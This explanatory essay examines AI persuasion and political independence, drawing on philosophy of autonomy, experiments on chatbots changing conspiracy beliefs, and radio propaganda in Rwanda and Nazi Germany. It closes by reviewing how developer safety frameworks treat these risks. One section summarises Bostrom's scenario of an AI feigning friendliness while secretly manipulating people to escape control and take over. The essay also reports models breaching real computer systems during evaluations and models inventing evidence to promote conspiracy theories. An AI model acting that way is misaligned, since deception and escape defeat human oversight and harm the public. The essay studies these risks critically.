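One idea is that independent people's views are their own. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that people are autonomous when they reflect critically on what moves them and accept it as their own. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't is not autonomous about smoking. The reflection must also have what Dworkin called procedural independence, which means that no influence makes it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice, 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists manipulation and coercion among such influences. It adds that on this kind of theory any values are compatible with autonomy, provided that people accept them on their own. A devoted follower of a party can therefore be autonomous if she accepted its values in that way.

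The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes autonomy, which concerns where people's desires come from, from freedom, which concerns whether people can act on them. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit starts from the Roman contrast between a free person and a slave in *Liberdade como antipoder*, a Portuguese translation of his 1996 article on freedom as "antipower". He defines domination, in a passage quoted in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, as one person having power over another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* explains that power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will, without having to justify it or consider the interests of those subject to it. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because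 the master could change his mind.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with what citizens do together. He thought a public rules itself only if everybody affected by its laws could accept them after a discussion in which people are swayed only by the better argument. Anyone with something relevant to say must be able to join the discussion and have an equal chance to contribute, and the participants must mean what they say. No real debate fully meets this standard, but some come much closer than others.

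### A truthful monopolist

Suppose one party owns an AI that everybody in the country talks to. Each year the party picks a policy, and by December the AI has persuaded 95% of citizens to support it. The AI never threatens anyone and says only true things. This year the party wants a dam, so nearly everyone comes to want one. If the party had wanted to protect the valley instead, nearly everyone would have wanted that.

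Selecting facts could be enough to achieve this. Suppose there are 20 known facts about the dam, ten for and ten against, and each should raise or lower the odds that it is a good idea by a factor of 1.5. Someone who starts undecided and hears all 20 will stay undecided. If they hear only the ten favourable facts, they will reach odds of about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰), or a probability of 98%. Hearing only the other ten would lower the probability to 2%. The listener's only mistake in either case is to treat the facts they heard as a fair sample.

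On Dworkin's account, there may be little wrong with this, since a citizen who supports the dam can list her reasons, think them over and stand by them. It is hard to say, though, whether the party's selection makes her reflection alien to her, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such theories must specify what procedural independence requires. If hidden selection counts as manipulation, as Breakey thinks it does when the listener has no reason to expect it, she isn't autonomous. But a rule against all selection would also rule out the influence of parents, teachers and newspapers, leaving hardly anyone autonomous. Vice argues that people can meet both of Dworkin's conditions without being autonomous, and the monopolist's citizens might be a good example. Other theories give more weight to a person's relations with others, which is how *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* reads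 Joseph Raz. On such a theory, the party's position would matter as well as the citizen's reasons.

Pettit counts deception, but not honest argument, as interference, so it matters why the AI tells the truth. If the AI is honest only because the party chooses it, the party resembles the kind master, because it could order the AI to lie tomorrow. If a court enforced honesty, the party would still decide which facts the whole country heard, and could decide purely in its own interest. The citizens' contentment would not make them free. IEET's *Freedom*, a discussion of Pettit's work, uses the example of a prisoner who learns to want only what the warden wants. The prisoner is no longer frustrated, but it would be absurd to call him free. In the monopolist's country, the party that controls the citizens would also teach them what to want.

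*Does a Mugger Dominate?* finds Pettit's definition ambiguous. If the mere capacity to interfere is enough, domination is everywhere, since any charming neighbour could deceive a few villagers. If only actual interference counts, a party that never deceives anyone dominates nobody. One way to resolve this is to ask how lasting the power is and whether people can avoid it. Villagers can stop visiting a charming neighbour, and other neighbours can contradict him, but nobody in the example can avoid the party's AI.

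For Habermas, the main damage would be to public discussion. Suppose a farmer knows that the rock under the site is cracked. In an open debate, his neighbours would hear about it and somebody might check. In the monopolist's country, almost nobody will hear about it unless the party finds it useful. The country still holds elections, but voters only repeat back the policy that the party picked, even if it picked well.

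### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the AI begins every conversation by announcing that the party owns it and that it will give only the party's side. If the party could have found ten true facts for either policy, a perfectly careful listener would learn nothing from hearing ten for the dam and would stay at 50%. If the AI still persuaded 95% of people, most of them must have failed to allow for how the facts were selected. That seems the likelier outcome, given how little labels and warnings achieved in the experiments described earlier. Disclosure removes most of what a follower of Dworkin could object to, since the party no longer hides anything. It does much less to reduce domination, because people can know who has power over them and still be subject to it, as slaves generally are.

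An equally good AI run by the opposition helps more, provided everyone talks to both. Citizens then hear all 20 facts, and the opposition has every reason to publicise the cracked rock, so neither party can get its way at will. But rivals can share interests. Neither party would have much reason to let its AI mention a proposal to limit what parties may do with AI, and on that subject citizens would be no better off than before. They would also be watching two machines argue, whereas Habermas wanted them to take part.

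The case is harder to judge when people consent. If they sign up for the party's AI each January, knowing exactly how it works, Dworkin's account gives little ground for complaint, because relying on a trusted adviser can be a considered choice. For Pettit, a lot depends on whether they can leave. An AI that can persuade nearly everyone of anything can also persuade them to renew, so their consent would mean more if they gave it after several months without the AI. Their consent also doesn't cover people who refused, such as the farmer who would still lose his valley if 80% signed up and then voted for the dam.

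Finally, suppose an independent court that the party cannot overrule makes the AI present the strongest facts on both sides. The AI might be as skilled as before, but no one could pick the conclusion in advance. The objection about power therefore depends less on how persuasive the AI is than on who sets its aim and who can stop them.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many people's views were not very independent before they met an AI. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory often learned it from people who chose which evidence to show them, and may never have met anyone with the knowledge and patience to answer it. An AI that supplied the missing facts could give that person more control over their opinions.

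*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether talking with an AI could change people's belief in conspiracy theories. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then talked with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. Some discussed the theory with the model, which was instructed to answer their evidence, and the rest discussed something unrelated. Among those who discussed the theory, belief in it fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

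In 2026 the journal Science attached an expression of concern to the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had put extraneous rows into the public data. In the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September, the main analyses cover 2,044 people and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, so the main finding looks sound. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that belief in those theories fell too.

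The method works even when there are few facts to cite. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. When almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more often urged caution and asked open questions.

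A drop in belief doesn't show that people have become better at judging for themselves. If they had, they should do better next time without help, and the results on that are mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less likely than the comparison groups to think that most people would never learn the truth about a second attempt on his life. But people who had discussed Kirk were no less suspicious than others about a later attack on a church in Michigan, though they scored 3.3 points lower on belief in conspiracies generally. Less suspicion isn't necessarily better judgement either, since some conspiracies are real. A better test would be to mix real plots with invented ones and measure how well people can tell which are real.

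*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments mentioned earlier, in which AI was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. The 3,996 American participants each named a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version produced similar results.

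One of these experiments resembles the case of the truthful monopolist. The researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. It still moved people towards theories that were nearly all false, although a fact-checking model rated only about 6% of its claims as clearly false. So an AI can mislead people with true statements, but this is much harder when most of the evidence is on the other side. A rule that an AI must tell the truth would probably protect people less in an argument about a dam, where plenty of facts support each side.

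### Moving people to the middle

AI persuasion might also help a divided public talk. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 Americans rate American support for Ukraine from 1 (stop it) to 7 (do whatever it takes to win), excluding anyone who chose the midpoint. One chatbot argued for the midpoint, while another encouraged people in the view they already held. People who talked to the first ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than those who talked to the second, and a difference was still detectable a month later. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, although most people kept the same answer. People also said they could better understand someone who disagreed with them.

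In a second experiment, on immigration, the chatbot was no more effective than a written list of the same arguments or a human persuader with a dollar at stake. All three groups moved towards the middle on average, but the experiment had no control group. Since Walter again left out people who began at the midpoint, anyone who answered a little carelessly was more likely to land closer to it the second time. Some of the movement may therefore have happened without persuasion.

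It is also debatable whether moving to the middle is a gain. Citizens can disagree strongly and still reason well together, so on Habermas's view the better understanding of opponents is more valuable than the shift in opinion. On Ukraine, the midpoint was to keep the current level of support. Walter chose the midpoint as a neutral target, and it was also the most popular answer, but whoever writes the scale decides what the midpoint is. A government could put its own policy there and describe a campaign to win everyone over to it as depolarisation. Walter suggests that public bodies such as the Library of Congress could offer such chatbots, and warns that partisans and foreign adversaries could use the same technique.

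### Whether good results answer the objection about power

It would be odd to call people victims because an AI gave them accurate reasons to drop a false belief, but Pettit's objection applies even to kind masters, so good results don't answer it. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues told four commercial models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. That result was good for its users, but it depended on decisions by OpenAI that users had no say in and that the company could reverse.

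A defender of AI persuasion can reply that people reasonably depend on experts, such as doctors, whose advice they can rarely check. But patients can get a second opinion, and doctors can lose their licences. Good results count for more when safeguards like these help produce them, because the results should then survive a change of owner. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a corrective conversation undid the harm, but in the monopolist's country only the party could provide one.

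Other things matter besides independence. If an AI persuaded people to take a vaccine that saved thousands of lives, the benefit might justify some unchecked power for a while, even though people would still lose some independence.

### Gradual harm to public reasoning

Public reasoning could get worse even without an AI like the monopolist's, which nobody has. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that persuasion tools would probably improve slowly, that defences would improve too, and that society would end up reasoning modestly worse overall. Political and religious movements would use the tools to win converts and to make their existing members harder to win over. The biggest movements would have the most money and data to build better tools, so he expected fewer, stronger and more uniform ideologies. People might also protect themselves by ignoring arguments and trusting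 whoever seems to be on their side. None of this depends on any one campaign succeeding. Kokotajlo thought even a small decline would matter because it would make society worse at noticing and solving its other problems, including those caused by AI. He offered little evidence beyond his impression that public reasoning had already got worse in the internet age.

A public can become less accurate even as each of its members becomes more accurate. Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether a dam is safe, and each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right 99.9% of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. Now suppose each person adopts the answer of one of five assistants, each used by about a fifth of the voters and right 70% of the time. Every voter is more likely to be right than before, but the majority is right only when at least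 three of the assistants are. That happens 84% of the time if the assistants' mistakes are independent, and less often if they tend to make the same ones.

Even if voters were never independent in this way, AI could still reduce the number of separate sources they rely on and their ability to leave one for another. Voters took their opinions from churches, landlords and party newspapers, and propagandists managed without computers. People in a village with two newspapers made their mistakes in two large blocks, so the village was never right 99.9% of the time. Kokotajlo partly agrees that this is nothing new, since he thinks people have lived with something like it for thousands of years. This history is a good reason to doubt that there was a golden age of free debate, but it doesn't show that AI would make no difference.

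Some evidence also suggests that public discussion is harder to spoil than private opinion. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After conversations that argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Conversations meant to promote a theory never raised the share willing to post in its favour by more than 9 points, and even the largest rises could have been due to chance. If people behave this way on real platforms, corrections should spread further than errors, though voters can still act on beliefs they never post about.

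Whether AI makes a public more or less independent will depend partly on what it replaces. If a village's only newspaper belongs to a company building a dam there, the villagers would probably gain from having five competing assistants. But a country that replaced dozens of newspapers with one or two assistants could lose a good deal of independence, even if the assistants never lied.

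## How the danger compares with physical harm

A country could lose its independence to a few AI assistants without a single death. Whether propaganda is a smaller danger than physical harm depends on more than the number of deaths. Harms also differ in how likely they are, how many people they reach, how badly they hurt each person, and whether anyone can undo them, notice them or work out who caused them. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

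| | AI propaganda | AI-guided weapons | Biological agents | Sabotage of computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Happens already, mostly with small effects | Armies already use them | Rare, but AI could help more people try | AI models have already broken into real systems |
| People affected | Possibly everyone who uses an assistant | Those within range | Possibly millions | Everyone who depends on the system |
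| Harm to each | Usually slight | Death or injury | Death or illness | Usually loss or disruption, sometimes death |
| Reversible | Yes, if someone can still argue back | No, for the dead | No, for the dead | Mostly |
| Noticed | Often not | At once | Within days or weeks | Usually soon |
| Traced to a culprit | Hard | Often possible | Hard | Hard |

### Where the ranking changes

Propaganda is more likely than an engineered epidemic but does much less harm to each person, so comparing the two dangers means weighing both likelihood and harm. Suppose a country faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an engineered disease that would kill 100,000 people, for an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that propaganda is certain to turn a million people a year against a vaccine that saves one life for every 5,000 people who take it. The propaganda would cause 200 deaths a year, twice the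 expected toll of the disease. But if the disease would kill a million people, its expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, five times that of the propaganda. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the worst attack one considers plausible, and there is very little evidence about such attacks.

This calculation counts only deaths. People also value their independence, and some risk their lives for it, for example by protesting under a dictatorship. If each of the 50 million would accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of death to avoid a year under the truthful monopolist described earlier, the loss would be as bad as 500 deaths. But this method fails once the monopolist has succeeded, because contented citizens would accept no risk to get rid of the party.

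The same problem affects reversibility. Death is permanent, whereas Costello and colleagues undid a false belief with one more conversation, which seems a strong reason to rank physical harm as worse. But survivors of an attack know they need to recover, and a successfully manipulated public may not. Manipulation that kept a government in power for generations could outlast the damage from most wars. Physical harm is still worse at the extreme, since a disease that killed everyone would leave nobody to recover.

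Investigators respond to a bombing the same day, but an engineered outbreak can look natural and, like covert propaganda, may not be recognized as deliberate. Propaganda that reaches millions of people through public posts leaves evidence for investigators to find. An AI assistant that slants its answers is harder to detect because it influences people in private conversations.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

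Propaganda can also cause physical harm. The best-known evidence comes from Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority led a genocide against the Tutsi minority between April and July 1994. At least 500,000 people died. A popular radio station, RTLM, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the station caused. Comparing villages with and without reception would be misleading, because RTLM's founders may have placed its transmitters where people were already more hostile or more likely to listen. Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills to get around this problem:

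1. Software predicted from the transmitters' positions and a digital map how much of each village could receive the station.
2. Records from local courts showed how many people in each village faced prosecution for violence in the genocide.
3. The analysis compared villages in the same district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception came mainly from whether a hill happened to block the signal.

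Across 1,065 villages, full reception of RTLM raised the number of people prosecuted by 62–69% compared with no reception. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, so access to radio itself was probably not the cause. Nationally, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths.

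The effect was larger for organised militias, where RTLM accounted for an estimated 29% of participants. About 6,000 people joined militias because of reception in their own villages, and about 16,000 more because of reception in neighbouring villages.

The broadcasts were partly coercion as well as persuasion. They also told people that the government would not punish killing or looting, and that it would treat Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of moderate Hutus. Some listeners may have hated Tutsis no more than before but concluded that refusing was dangerous.

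### The dispute over the estimate

The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular view that radio drove the genocide. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* describes a survey of 210 perpetrators chosen at random from 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most had joined after someone recruited them in person. The surviving transcripts suggest that the most extreme broadcasts came after mid-May, when most of the killing was over, but only four of the 34 transcripts are known to come from the peak month.

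These findings conflict less with the 10% estimate than they seem to. Straus argued that radio was not the principal cause, and the estimate attributes 90% of participation to other causes. Straus also found that radio had spurred on some hard-line leaders, who then went from house to house recruiting others. Those recruits could truthfully say that radio had not persuaded them to take part, even if their recruiter had acted because of a broadcast.

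*Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, summarises a later article by Gordon Danning that takes the criticism further. Danning argues that radio reception is a poor measure of listening, because Rwandans often gathered to listen wherever the signal was good. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop and then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also found that leaving radio reception out of the statistical model hardly changed how well it predicted violence in each area.

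It is fair to question how well listening was measured, but random errors in measuring who listened would usually make the station's effect look smaller than it was. The station could also have had a large effect even if reception was a poor predictor of which villages were most violent. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, a typical difference in reception changed participation by about 12%. If violence typically varied between villages by a factor of two, reception would explain only about 3% of the variation, yet the station could still have drawn tens of thousands of people into the violence.

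The 10% figure is uncertain because the estimate for ordinary civilians is only weakly significant and prosecutions are an imperfect record of who killed. According to Good Authority, a political science site, the estimate also can't disprove Straus's main point that broadcasts mattered only in a broader context of violence. In 1994 Rwanda was in a civil war, its president had just been assassinated, and its schools had long taught ethnic stereotypes.

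### Who controlled German radio

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, studied the effect of radio on voting before and after the Nazis took control of it. When the democratic Weimar government introduced political news that favoured it, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, radio broadcast pro-Nazi material, and by the election that March the effect had reversed. This reversal is strong evidence that the broadcasts influenced votes, because a lasting difference between the areas, such as wealth, would not suddenly reverse its effect.

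Once the Nazis were firmly in power, radio also encouraged ordinary citizens to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities, especially in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts discouraged these acts.

The same channel protected a democracy and then helped destroy it, depending on who controlled the channel. That is a good reason to worry about who controls a widely used assistant, even one that does no harm today. The German results also suggest that propaganda for violence depends on hostility that people already feel. This fits the earlier petition experiments, where AI conversations increased action mainly among people who already agreed.

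Knowledge of the audience might matter more for inciting violence than for shifting average opinion. A hateful message broadcast nationally repels some people and excites others. An AI that could tell them apart could send the message only to the receptive ones, so nobody else would hear it and object. It also would not need to persuade many people. Winning over one person in 10,000 would rarely change an election, but in a country of 50 million it would produce 5,000 recruits, who could recruit others. None of the persuasion experiments tested anything like this, and doing so would be unethical, so a small average effect on opinion is not much reassurance.

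Access to other sources seems to weaken propaganda. RTLM's effect was about half as large in areas where primary schooling was six percentage points more common. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers, though better-educated areas may have differed in other ways.

Governments at the time did not treat the broadcasts as an emergency. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal. The US Department of Defense estimated that this would cost about $4 million, and officials decided against it, partly out of concern for free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty. Even if the broadcasts caused only 500 deaths, a hundredth of the speculative estimate, jamming the station from the start would have cost about $8,000 per life saved.

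### Physical power through other people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described another link between manipulation and force in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI with its own aims would have no body, but it could get people to act for it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. The AI would pretend to be friendly while preparing in secret. It could use manipulation to escape human control, win supporters and steer what people did. Supporters could supply money, computers or weapons until the AI no longer needed them.

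The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to Bostrom's assumption that much greater intelligence would bring correspondingly greater power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans dominant, but Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans did not make any animal dominant. An AI might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse, far more intelligent but not in charge.

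The experiments on persuasion give this objection some support. Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of everyone else, and no model has come close to that in persuasion. In text, the models were much more persuasive than human experts, but most of their effect on people soon faded.

But an AI might not need a superpower. It could search millions of users for the few who are both well placed and easily led. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer mentioned earlier, risked his job for a much weaker chatbot. Keeping a plan secret would be harder. If it needed ten people and each had a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten would do so is only 35% (0.9¹⁰).

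Such an AI might find it easier to break into computers than to persuade people. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. There is no comparable case of an AI gaining physical power by persuading people.

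Human rulers have always needed persuasion because they depend on soldiers and police who could refuse orders. Harari expects persuasion to make weapons unnecessary, but autonomous weapons could equally reduce the need for persuasion, because a ruler with enough of them would need fewer willing soldiers. If so, AI-guided weapons might threaten political independence more than AI persuasion does, even in a country where nobody fired them.

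### How institutions rank the risks

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and describe what they will do if a model has them, but they disagree about persuasion.

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it in April 2025. The new version tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

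- there is a plausible way for the ability to lead to severe harm
- tests can measure the ability
- the harm could be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- the harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale or cost
- the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without specifying which ones it failed. The definition of severe harm makes it hard for political manipulation to qualify, because a stolen election counts only if it kills people or costs a great deal of money. RTLM would probably have met that definition, if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is even roughly right. But RTLM used two radio transmitters, so an AI that caused the same harm might fail the test of novelty and fall outside the framework, however severe the harm.

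The company argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion by investigating influence operations and through its other rules, which ban the use of its products for political campaigning. These measures apply to users' actions, so they offer little protection if the owner of an assistant uses it to persuade people.

The change also removed a possible obstacle to releasing new models. Under the original framework, a model was rated "high" risk for persuasion if its writing was about as persuasive as the best human writing. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Models have since outperformed champion debaters in text, so OpenAI might have had to hold some back or make them less persuasive. This doesn't show that the company changed the rule for that reason.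 Safety experts were divided over the update as a whole, and several praised its clearer categories.

OpenAI's attention has since moved further towards cybersecurity. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, after the Hugging Face breach and signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. None of the reported reasons for the rewrite concerned persuasion. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework.

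Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers a model that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations so systematically and substantially that one could reasonably expect severe harm. The company described the threshold as exploratory.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its October 2024 version, acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them, on the grounds that nobody yet understood the ability well enough. Better research could remove that objection, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm would still exclude many political harms.

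The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts and backed by more than 30 governments, discusses manipulation alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons but does not rank them. It found that, in experiments, AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that real uses of AI for manipulation are documented but not yet widespread. It discusses overreliance on AI and other risks to human autonomy separately from malicious use, but the owner of a trusted assistant could exploit its users' reliance to manipulate them.

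### Thresholds for a harm that accumulates

A model reaches OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological weapons if it could give a person with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. One success could be a disaster, so it makes sense to test what the model can do for one user. The harm from political manipulation builds up over many conversations. It depends on how far a model shifts opinions, how many people it reaches and how long the shifts last, and a test before release measures only the first of these well.

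Suppose a campaign's chatbot shifts opinions by 16 points but reaches only 20,000 people, while a popular assistant shifts them by one point and reaches 40 million. Multiplying the shift by the number of people gives 320,000 for the chatbot and 40 million for the assistant, 125 times as much. Researchers testing both in a laboratory would flag the chatbot but probably not the assistant.

Gradual improvement causes a similar problem. If each new model is half a point more persuasive than the last, no single release will look alarming, but after ten releases the increase will be five points. A fixed limit would catch this, but the exact number would be hard to justify, because a model at 15 points is hardly more dangerous than one at 14.

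Regulators already face this difficulty with air pollution, where no single breath is a catastrophe, so they limit average exposure over a year. A comparable rule for AI would limit a widely used assistant's average political slant over a year, and would become stricter as the assistant gained users. Auditors could measure the slant with repeated questions, as described earlier. But regulators would have to define a neutral answer, and a government could abuse that definition as easily as it could abuse the midpoint in a depolarisation campaign.
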